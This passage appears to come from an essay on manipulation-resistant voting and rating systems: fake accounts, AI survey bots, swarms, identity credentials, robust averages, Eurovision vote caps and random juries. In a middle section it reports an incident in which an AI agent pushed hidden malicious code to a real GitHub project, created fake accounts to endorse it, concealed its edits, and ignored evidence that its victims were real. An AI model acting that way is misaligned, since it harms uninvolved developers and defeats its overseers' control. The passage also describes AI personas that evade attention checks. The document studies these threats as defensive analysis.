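A million people who vote this way will therefore reach the wrong verdict about 31% of the time, although they would almost never do so if they voted without seeing one another's choices. Nearly all of their votes add no information. An attacker who casts the first two votes can cause the same error every time, as long as the others believe those votes are honest. The final margin could be close to a million votes even though the attacker cast only two.

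Real people copy less mechanically than this. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured how much they copy in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomized experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months they gave some of 101,281 new comments an immediate upvote and others an immediate downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than someone who saw an untouched comment. These comments' final scores were 25% higher on average.

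The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. They made further downvotes more likely, but they also prompted other users to upvote the comments, which cancelled the damage. People seem to have been more willing to upvote a comment that looked unfairly treated than to downvote one that looked overrated. Copying raised the ratings of upvoted comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but had no clear effect on several other subjects.

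In the experiment, a single vote per comment, cast at random, was enough to shift the average result. Someone promoting a particular comment could add more votes and choose when to cast them. The experiment does not show that copying leads people to false conclusions, because a comment has no correct score. Hiding the running total until people have voted would remove this kind of copying.

### AI survey respondents

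Fake accounts are the extreme case of dependence. If one actor fully controls a hundred accounts, *r* is 1 and their votes carry only as much information as one vote, but the mechanism counts a hundred. Making fake participants behave like different people long required human labour, but language models now do much of this work.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested this with a program that answers online opinion surveys as an invented person with a given age, income, education and so on. The program keeps its answers consistent with that character and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Some questions were meant to expose machines by asking for something most people cannot do, and the program often answered as if it could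 not do it either.

Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. At about five cents an answer, 52 would have cost $2.60. So few would have been enough because the polls were close. In a survey of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is 15 people, so 16 fake answers for the other side reverse it.

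Such a narrow lead is usually within a poll's margin of error, so a careful reader would not have relied on it. Reversing a 15-point lead in the same survey would take more than 225 fake answers. The calculation also leaves out what it takes to get fake respondents into a survey company's pool, which may ask for identity documents or invite people by post. Even so, attention checks are no longer good evidence that a respondent is human, which matters to anyone who uses online surveys or paid raters to check a decision. Proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct person, addresses a different part of the problem.

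### Swarms and public comments

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) extends the concern to public debate. A swarm here is a large group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time and work towards a common goal. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same messages at the same moments, which made them fairly easy to find. Members of a swarm can write in different styles, join different communities and adjust to the replies they get, with little human supervision. They can create the impression that many unconnected people have come to the same view.

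The article mainly warns about what existing tools make possible and provides little evidence of how common or effective such swarms are. It does identify a gap in defences that look for correlations in accounts' visible behaviour, such as X's search for suspiciously similar raters. The accounts in a swarm can behave differently in every way except in supporting the same verdict.

Public consultations are an easy target because anyone may submit a comment and agencies rarely check who wrote it. People were faking comments in bulk before current AI existed. In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had supplied about 8.5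 million in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million against it under invented names.

In 2025 the agency that regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area proposed rules to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a political consultant had organised the comments through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

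Three denials do not show that most of the comments were false. The rules also had real opponents, including businesses that would have had to pay for the change, so the comments may not have altered the result. Officials are supposed to weigh the arguments in a consultation, not count the comments, so 20,000 versions of one argument should matter no more than a single good one. But board members may reasonably take 20,000 comments as a sign of public opinion, and AI makes those comments easy to fake.

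### An AI agent that made its own supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent invented supporters for itself without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had tasked models with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in ten of them a model acted on the real internet against people or organisations unrelated to the test. Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts, including nine of those ten, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the tenth.

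In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It then looked for a project whose software it believed the machine downloaded (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It submitted a change with hidden malicious code to this project, whose developers had no connection with AISI. It also got past the site's sign-up checks, created several accounts under false identities and, as The Record reported, used them to endorse its own change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

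The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The maintainer could reject the change however many accounts endorsed it, because there was no formal vote on GitHub. The fake accounts could succeed only if the maintainer took their approval as a sign that others had checked the code. They failed because the maintainer judged the change itself. The same accounts could have succeeded in a project that accepted any change with three approvals from registered users.

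For the test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the public could not have used the models in this form. The instructions did not specifically forbid deceiving people. In some attempts, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the task nearly impossible within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the misconduct, because some of it occurred in attempts with correct instructions.

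Mythos 5 had described the people it was deceiving as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

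Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment", and newer models attacked less often in replays. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in AISI's replays, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. AISI has seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. The incident still shows that a current model can carry out a small deception campaign, from researching the target to writing the endorsements, without a person directing each step.

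Repeated tests of AI agents can also fail to be independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator who treats such runs as independent evidence would count some of the same behaviour twice.

### Leaving the check to someone else

The maintainer who turned down the malicious code was clearly responsible for that decision. A larger group of reviewers might have done worse. If a lone reviewer carefully examines 90% of changes, 10% go unexamined. If three reviewers each examine only half of the changes because the other two are there, there are 12.5% that none of them examines, even if they choose independently which changes to examine.

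Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), participants heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. Only 31% did so when they believed four others were listening.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating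 at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

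Teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. An agent that did notice was less likely to fix the problem if the fault lay outside its own part of the work. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

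That adjustment probably makes the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and it already knew how each attempt had turned out. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A program that misses more sepsis cases also comes closer to the cost target, so some of the difference may reflect how teams weighed the two goals.

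Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code. This brought teams close to the level of a single agent in nearly every case. Putting one programmer in charge of safety led to more testing, but the written requirements alone did not, so they seem to have worked by making the programmers more cautious.

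Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the agents in their teams was hostile. A safety lead would help against an attacker who relies on nobody checking the whole system, because that becomes one agent's job. It would help less against an attacker who knows a weakness in the underlying model, because the lead runs on the same model as the other eight agents, and whatever reliably fools them is likely to fool the lead too.

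## Limiting how much one actor can weigh

A platform can stay open to everyone and still limit how much any one actor counts. It can check identities, make newcomers earn their influence, combine ratings in a way that reduces the effect of extreme ones, or cap the number of votes per person.

### Checking who is a person

Identity checks try to ensure that each participant is a different person. Most do this indirectly, by counting something that is inconvenient to have many of. A phone check counts phone numbers, which cost an attacker on X about $3 a month each. A minimum account age limits the count to accounts opened before a cutoff. If the minimum is six months, someone who hears on Monday about a vote on Friday can't create an eligible account in time, though they may be able to buy one. A patient attacker can open accounts well in advance. The rule also excludes honest newcomers, including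 those who join because they heard about the attack.

Documents are harder to multiply than phone numbers, since few people can produce ten genuine passports. But requiring them also loses honest participants, because some people have no passport and others won't send a copy to a website just to rate a fact-check. Suppose 1,000 honest people would vote, each right 60% of the time, which gives the correct verdict an expected margin of 200 votes. An attacker has 250 fake accounts, and a document check stops 100 of them. If every honest voter stays, the remaining 150 hostile votes are too few to overcome that margin, but if the check puts off 30% of the honest voters, the expected margin falls to 140 and the attacker still comes out ahead.

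*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that reveals less. An issuer, such as a government office, gives someone a credential after confirming that they are a real person who has not already received one. The holder can prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing who they are. Each website receives a different pseudonym, so two sites can't compare their users, but a single site can recognise a second account opened with the same credential.

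The protection depends on the issuers. If a site accepts credentials from five of them, one person may be able to collect all five and open five accounts. By Douceur's formula, a vote could then withstand only a fifth as large a share of hostile people. Issuers also have to persuade the public to take part. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues a credential of this kind after scanning a person's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the scans.

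Even a perfect credential proves only that a real person obtained it. The holder may lend it to another person or an AI agent, or vote the way a favourite influencer or someone paying them suggests. An attacker who needs 21 votes to overturn a margin of 20 could offer 21 real people $10 each, or $210 in total. With identity checks, an attacker has to pay for people's cooperation instead of for accounts. This helps a lot against an attacker who would otherwise create 10,000 accounts, but little in a vote that 21 people can decide.

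### Influence that raters earn

A platform can also start every account with almost no influence and let it earn more. The platform accepts that some accounts are fake or hostile, and tries to give weight only to people whose judgement has proved useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarizes one such method, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami had introduced the year before. They meant it for sites that recommend articles or films, such as Digg, where a side market already let people pay for high ratings.

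The limiter processes ratings in the order they arrive. Suppose the site predicts how much a reader will like an article, and a rater's opinion changes that prediction. When the reader later rates the article, the software checks whether the change moved the prediction closer to the reader's actual rating or further from it. It keeps a running balance for each rater, adding the improvements and subtracting the damage. On the next article, it restricts the rater's influence so that they can do no more damage than their balance plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate from all of them together.

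As a simplified example, suppose the error on one article runs from 0 to 1, and the site wants to limit the total damage from 100 fake accounts to 1. Each new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01, so the software gives their first opinion a weight of 1%. If an honest rater's opinions at full weight would reduce the error by 0.1 each time, the first one adds 0.001 to the allowance, which raises the rater's weight by a tenth, to 1.1%. The weight keeps growing by a tenth with each useful rating and reaches 100% after 49 of them. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts, the site has to start everyone at 0.01%, and the same rater needs 97 useful ratings to reach full weight. If the site wants to withstand a million, the rater needs 145.

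Until then, the site is ignoring most of what an honest person knows. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to

$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

In 2008 they proved that any system with the same resistance must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows at the same rate. This is because someone who guesses at random will sometimes be right several times in a row, and for a while will look just like someone with good judgement. The more accounts an attacker can create, the longer the lucky streaks among them, and the longer the site has to wait before it trusts anybody. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a resistant system has to ignore every rater, which makes it useless. A system where raters earn their influence therefore still needs some identity check to keep *n* down.

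The limiter does badly against an attacker who behaves well for a long time to win one verdict. In the example with 100 accounts, such an attacker gives 49 useful ratings, reaches full weight, and then uses it for one false rating. The earlier ratings reduced errors by about 1.06 in total and the false one adds at most 1, so by the limiter's measure the attacker has still done slightly more good than harm. Resnick and Sami say explicitly that they limit net damage, not the damage to any one item. That is the right aim for a site that wants good recommendations on average. But an attacker who wants one verdict has no use for the account afterwards, so they lose nothing by ruining its record.

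Building the record takes work. A rater who copies earlier opinions gains almost nothing, because the prediction has already moved, so the attacker has to give useful ratings before others do. But 49 ratings would cost only $2.45 at the five cents of labour per rating that Selvam and colleagues assumed for X. The platform could add a fixed limit, so that no rater ever moves a single item's error by more than 0.1. The attacker would then need at least ten seasoned accounts to do the same damage, but the platform would also lose much of what its best raters know, which is why Resnick and Sami rejected fixed limits.

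The method also works only if its operator can later find out who was right. A film site can wait for the viewer's own rating. A fact-checking programme or a grants committee usually has no comparable check. If it uses its own final verdict instead, it rewards agreement with the winning side, as UMA's penalties do.

A later paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Under its protocol, each honest user's worst-case total loss grows more slowly than their number of dealings, so the average loss per dealing shrinks over time. This guarantee, too, covers only totals, so an honest user could still lose the dealing that mattered most.

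### Averages that resist extreme ratings

When people give scores instead of yes-or-no votes, the choice of average also affects how much one rater can change the result. Suppose ten people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 and give it 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mean and the median are both 5, and so is a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest.

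Suppose three of the ten, who would have given 4, 5 and 6, work for an attacker and each give 10 instead. The last column of the table shows the result if they each gave 1,000 on a scale with no upper limit, such as an estimate in dollars.

| Method | No attack | Three ratings of 10 | Three ratings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.5 | 303.5 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 5.0 | 6.3 | 171.3 |
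| Trimmed mean, dropping three at each end | 5.0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If a proposal needs a score of 6 to pass, the attacker wins under the first two methods and loses under the other two. Dropping the two highest and two lowest ratings hardly helps, because one of the three hostile ratings is still counted.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the ratings that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. With ten ratings, the breakdown point is 10% for the mean, 30% and 40% for the two trimmed means, and 50% for the median. No method that treats all ratings alike can have a breakdown point above 50%, because once half the ratings are hostile, no one can tell from the numbers which half is honest. An attacker below the breakdown point can still shift the result. The three hostile raters moved the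 median from 5 to 5.5, which would be enough if the proposal needed 5.5 to pass.

This protection also limits the influence of honest people who know more than the others. If seven raters give a program 8 out of 10 and three others, who found a security hole, give it 1, the mean is 5.9 but the median is 8. The median would be the same if the three were saboteurs. In a yes-or-no vote, the median adds nothing to majority voting, because with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, it is the majority verdict.

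The breakdown point is also a share of the people who rated the item, not of all the platform's members. If four honest people have rated it, four hostile ratings are enough to break the median, and if none has, one is enough. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem, which arises on large platforms because most people rate only a tiny fraction of the items. The paper looks for methods in which removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a fixed amount *L*. A group of *F* hostile voters can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*, however few honest people have rated the item.

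One of their methods adds a pull towards zero, which serves as a neutral starting score. It chooses the score *z* that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n} |z-\theta_n|$$

where *θ*ₙ is voter *n*'s rating. The sum on its own would give the median. The first term holds the score back, and its pull grows with the distance from zero, whereas each rating pulls with the same force however extreme it is. If *L* is 0.1 and the only rating is 1,000, the score is 0.1. Three ratings of 1,000 bring it to 0.3.

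Good items with few ratings are affected in the same way. If seven honest people each give an item 5, its score is 0.7, and it takes 50 such ratings to reach 5. A second method from Allouah and colleagues limits how far each rating can lie from a central score and widens the limits as more people take part. Once there are enough voters, it gives exactly the ordinary mean. With honest ratings between −5 and 5 and *L* at 0.1, their theorem guarantees this for 400 or more voters.

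These methods apply the limit to every item separately, so a long record of good behaviour gives an account no extra weight. This makes them better suited than the influence limiter to an attacker who wants a particular verdict. The attacker can still add accounts. When *L* is 0.1, moving a score by 2 points takes at least 20 of them, which is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get. A smaller *L* raises that number but also keeps more of the honest items near zero.

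Allouah and colleagues combine these tools in a system called Mehestan, which also adjusts for some people rating more harshly than others. They prove that it recovers preferences that everyone shares if enough people rate each item and any two voters have rated some of the same items. They suspect that no method that puts a fixed limit on each voter's influence could guarantee the same for preferences that only a majority shares. So when honest people disagree, a method that is guaranteed to limit attackers may not guarantee that the majority gets its way.

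### Votes per person at Eurovision

Sometimes the rules let one real person count many times, and the obvious remedy is a cap. The Eurovision Song Contest tightened its cap after the 2025 contest. In each participating country, the public and a jury of music professionals separately give 12 points to their favourite song, 10 to the next, then 8 and so on down to 1. Viewers pay for each vote, and until 2025 they could cast up to 20 with each payment method. ESCXTRA (2025), a fan site, pointed out that buying influence this way is fairly cheap in some countries, especially if most viewers vote only once or twice.

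At Eurovision in 2025, Israel's entry won the public vote in Belgium and Spain but got no points from the professional juries, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurovision Song Contest televoting rules to be adjusted*. Organisations funded by the Israeli government had run a large advertising campaign urging people to cast the maximum number of votes for the entry. Several broadcasters asked for an audit. Martin Green, the contest's director, replied that the organisers had checked the votes and had "no suspicion of bias or irregularities", according to The Algemeiner's *Eurovision Song Contest Changes Public Voting Rules After Israel Scandal*.

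The complaint and the answer can both be true. Every vote may have come, within the rules, from a real person who liked the song or wanted to support Israel. A small number of such people could still have outweighed a much larger audience. In Spain the song received 47,570 votes, according to the national broadcaster's data, cited in *How Effective Is The Televote’s Move To A Ten-Vote Maximum At Eurovision?* (Wright, 2026). At 20 votes each, 2,379 people could have cast them all, though the real number may have been far higher.

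For 2026 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which organises Eurovision, halved the cap to ten votes per payment method. It also barred broadcasters and artists from helping outside campaigns that could influence the result, according to ESCToday's *EBU to introduce major changes to the Eurovision voting rules*. To see what a lower cap can do, suppose 10,000 people vote in one country. 500 are committed supporters of one song who use every vote they can, and the other 9,500 cast an average of 1.5 votes each.

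| Rule | Votes from the 500 | Votes from the 9,500 | Share cast by the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 votes each | 10,000 | 14,250 | 41% |
| 10 votes each | 5,000 | 14,250 | 26% |
| 10 votes per card, nine cards each | 45,000 | 14,250 | 76% |
| One vote each | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

Halving the cap helps, but 26% of the vote would probably still win the country, because the other viewers divide their votes among more than 20 songs.

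The row with nine cards comes from a real test. Wright reports that during the second semi-final on May 14, 2026, one person with one device cast 90 votes for the same two countries in just under 16 minutes, using nine card numbers and nine email addresses. The system rejected none of them. Some of the cards were prepaid or virtual, which people can get without showing identification. The broadcast presented the limit as ten votes per person, but the limit applied to each payment method, so a determined voter could exceed many times over the cap that casual viewers obeyed.

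The EBU had also promised better detection of coordinated or fraudulent voting. An investigation found that security procedures had stopped attempts to influence the 2013 public vote, and the organisers declared the votes invalid, according to the EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest organisers tighten measures to ensure voting integrity* (2014). Enthusiastic voting is harder to police than fraud. Before the 2026 contest, the EBU formally warned Israel's broadcaster, KAN, about a direct call to give all ten votes to one song. Bulgaria then won with both the juries and the public, and Israel finished second overall. The result is weak evidence about the cap's effect, since nobody knows how the same audience would have voted under the old one.

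The EBU has since proposed a stricter rule. Each voter would vote only once, on the official website or app, ranking three favourite songs to receive 12, 10 and 8 points. The organisers want to prevent mobilised mass voting for individual countries, according to ntv's *ESC-Publikumsvoting soll komplett umgekrempelt werden* (2026). Telephone voting would end by 2028. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) reports that broadcasters have until January 8, 2027 to respond.

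Under this rule a committed supporter would count no more than a casual viewer, as in the last row of the table, and viewers could no longer show how strongly they feel about one song. A ranking would cost up to €1.99 in participating countries, three times the current price of a vote, which may put off people who would have voted only once. The limit of one ranking per voter also depends on how the system identifies voters. If it uses cards and email addresses, someone with nine of each could submit nine rankings for at most €17.91. If all 500 supporters in the example did this, they would cast 32% of the rankings.

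### A second body of judges

Eurovision's juries provide a different kind of limit. A campaign that captures a country's public vote wins 12 points there, but the jury has another 12 to give, so the campaign controls at most half of the result. In 2025 Israel's entry won the public vote overall, but Austria won the contest on the combined points. For 2026 the EBU brought juries back to the semi-finals, which the public alone had decided since 2023, and gave them roughly half the weight there too.

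Adding a second body, such as a jury alongside a public vote, helps when its mistakes and loyalties differ from those of the first. An advertisement aimed at millions of viewers may not impress a few music professionals. But this difference also makes disagreement hard to interpret, since a jury may give a popular song no points simply because its members have other tastes. Giving the jury half the weight also halves the say of all viewers, including those who voted sincerely as well as those who followed a campaign.

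Eurovision adds the jury and public results together, so a large enough lead with the public can still outweigh the juries. Requiring both groups to approve a decision would make it harder to pass and easier to block, as any higher threshold does.

The smaller body is also easier to approach in private. In 2022 the EBU found irregular voting patterns in six national juries in the second semi-final and replaced their scores with ones calculated from other countries' votes. Each jury then had five members. The EBU raised the number to seven for 2026, so anyone who wants to influence a country's jury still has only seven people to persuade.

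## Random selection, review and paid opposition

Limiting each actor's weight makes an attack harder, but it doesn't create opposition when honest people haven't noticed the case. An organisation can arrange that opposition itself by choosing who judges, reviewing results before they take effect, or paying someone to object.

### Choosing the judges by lot

Under random selection, the organisation draws the judges of each case by lot instead of letting participants choose their cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 members, 200 worked for an attacker and outvoted the 98 honest members who turned up. Suppose the organisation instead draws a panel of 101, and everyone it summons votes. The attacker's members make up 2% of the membership, so the panel contains about two of them. The other 99, who are each right 60% of the time, favour the correct result by about 20 votes. The correct result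 wins about 96% of the time, compared with 98% if there were no attacker.

The attackers lose because they can no longer all go to the same case. But they can still answer every summons, and honest members might not. If only 10% of honest members answer, the organisation must summon about 860 people to fill the 101-member panel. About 17 of the panel then work for the attacker. The 84 honest members favour the correct result by about 17 votes, which the attacker's votes cancel, so either verdict is about equally likely.

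| Honest members who answer | Attackers on the panel | Honest margin | Chance that the correct result wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 96% |
| 45% | 4 | 19 | 93% |
| 14% | 13 | 18 | 68% |
| 10% | 17 | 17 | 49% |
| 5% | 29 | 14 | 6% |
| 2% | 51 | 10 | close to 0% |

The two sides are level when 10.2% of honest members respond, the same turnout the open vote needed. A lottery among people who choose to respond keeps the proportions of an open vote, so the draw alone gives no protection. However, it means the organisation needs to persuade far fewer people. Paying $50 to each of 101 panel members costs about $5,000, whereas paying all 9,800 honest members the same amount to vote would cost $490,000.

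### Who answers a summons

Court juries are fairly near the top of the table. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports that in American courts that use a single letter to check and summon jurors, 45% of the people they write to are qualified and available. Most of the others are excused, ineligible or no longer at the address, and about 16% don't respond or appear. In California, 2.7 million of the 10.6 million people summoned in one year failed to appear, according to CBS News' *What happens when you skip jury duty?* With a 45% response, the correct result would have a 93% chance in the example, even if attackers never asked to be excused.

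Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly invited residents discuss a policy and make recommendations, cannot legally compel anyone to attend. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2–5% of the people contacted are willing to take part. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives a higher average, 15%, with a range from 4% for the most demanding assemblies to 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. In the example, the lower figure would be disastrous, and the higher one would leave the attacker with more than a one-in-four chance.

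Paying people appears to make them more willing to serve. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents to apply for a council that would give away €25 million of her inheritance. Haselmayer's *Participation in the Good Council* (2025) reports that 14.2% registered, when the organisers could have expected about 5%. Members received €1,200 per weekend, while Austria's official climate assembly had paid €100 and attracted less than half that share. Pay can't explain the whole difference, because the council was also in the news around the world and offered a rare chance to give away a fortune. In San Francisco, fewer people failed to appear for jury duty when a pilot programme paid jurors $100 a day instead of $15. The state extended the programme to other counties but later stopped funding it, and Alameda County Superior Court's *Jury Duty Pilot Program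 Suspended* (2025) announced an indefinite pause there.

Reminders are cheaper. In an experiment in Riverside County, California, some of 4,000 people summoned were sent a postcard and the rest were not. One more juror appeared for every ten postcards, and postcards that mentioned fines and jail worked best, according to *How to get more Jurors to the courthouse* (2012). Courts that send a second notice to people who ignore the first have 24–46% fewer failures to appear, according to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) in *Best Practices for Jury Summons Enforcement* (2009), though those courts may also be better run in other ways. Sometimes the address list is the problem. In Houston's county, 48% of people failed to respond in 2022, and many of them had never received the summons, according to NCSC's *Report recommends ways courts can increase juror response and participation* (2024).

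An online platform can decide which cases its volunteers see, even though it can't threaten anyone with jail. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses volunteer juries of buyers and sellers to settle refund disputes. Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied more than 630,000 of these cases from 2016 to 2018 in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*. The site assigned cases almost at random, and the median case had enough votes within 73 minutes, compared with three or four business days for Taobao's own staff. So a platform can assign cases to jurors on a very large scale. But the busiest 10% of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes, so an attacker's accounts could see far more than their share of cases by working harder than other jurors.

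Larger panels did little to correct bias on Taobao. Seller jurors were about 10% more likely than buyer jurors to side with a seller, although this changed at most 2% of verdicts. In a simulation, raising the number of votes needed to win from 7 to 16 reduced the affected cases by only 4–17% and could double the time to a verdict. The larger panels had to include less experienced jurors, who were more biased. Sending the ambiguous cases to experienced jurors reduced affected verdicts by at least 40%.

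### Quotas and bribes

People who answer an invitation also differ from those who don't. Austrians who thought wealth was unfairly distributed were about twice as likely to register for Engelhorn's council as those who thought it was fairly distributed. Organisers therefore usually set quotas for traits such as age and education when they draw the final panel from the volunteers. Engelhorn's council also had quotas for opinion. Its 50 members closely matched the Austrian population on all nine traits the organisers measured.

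Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. Engelhorn's council had 12 places for the 126 volunteers with only compulsory schooling, but 8 for the 502 graduates. Leaving the other quotas aside, a graduate who claimed to have left school early would have raised their chance of a place from 1.6% to 9.5%. Organisers can ask for a certificate or proof of age, but they can't check a stated opinion. Selection algorithms can limit how much such lies improve a volunteer's chances, which is one aim of *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024).

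A random draw is a good defence against bribery as long as the briber doesn't know who was chosen. In the example with full response, an attacker who wants even odds must increase the number of hostile members from 200 to about 1,670 before the draw. At $10 each, the extra 1,470 cost $14,700. Once the names are public, the attacker needs to bribe only about 15 honest panel members, which costs $150.

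The draw should therefore be hard to predict. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that widely used algorithms choose among only a few of the panels that would satisfy the quotas. They propose giving every valid panel the same chance. Drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas would do this but take far too long, so they wrote a program that produces the same probabilities quickly. It handled 78 of 86 real lotteries.

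The judges' names also have to stay secret after the draw. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a proposal for reversing fraudulent cryptocurrency payments, describes a draw in which each judge learns only of their own selection and can't prove it to anyone until all have voted. A briber could still publicly promise to pay any judge who turns out to have voted as the briber wanted, so individual votes would have to stay secret too. The paper also suggests removing judges who often vote with a small minority. Like UMA's penalties, this treats agreement as a sign of honesty, and it would discourage a judge who alone notices a forgery from voting against the others.

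### Time to react

Delay gives honest members a chance to notice an attack under way. The vote on Compound's $24 million shows why this can matter. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the votes in favour arrived within 34 minutes, shortly before voting closed. Two similar proposals had already failed, so opponents probably expected the third to fail too and didn't bother to vote.

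Pahari and colleagues examined the voting rules of 48 projects governed by tokens and found that only four had a defence against late votes. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. However, Lido's rule lets someone who wants to block a good proposal wait until the last day, when supporters can no longer respond. Extending the vote after any large late swing, in either direction, would avoid this.

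Another option is to treat the result as provisional. Most of the projects that vote directly on a blockchain wait one to three days before carrying out a decision, but nine carry it out immediately. A waiting period lets people who dislike the decision withdraw their money. It can stop the decision only if someone with the power to cancel it is paying attention.

Pahari and colleagues' review of past attacks includes ten attempts to take over a project by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At least one of the five projects that were successfully attacked, Yuan Finance, also had a vetoer, who did not cancel the proposal. Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and projects that appoint a vetoer may be more careful in general. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if review works only when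 the reviewer checks the proposals. Compound's token holders appointed a vetoer after they narrowly escaped an attack.

Some projects use delay in the opposite way, passing a proposal unless enough people object in time. Lido does this in one of its procedures, and Frax does it in its votes. This suits routine decisions, but a harmful proposal also passes if too few people object. Both projects reduce the risk by letting only approved parties start such votes.

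### Appeals to larger or more expert panels

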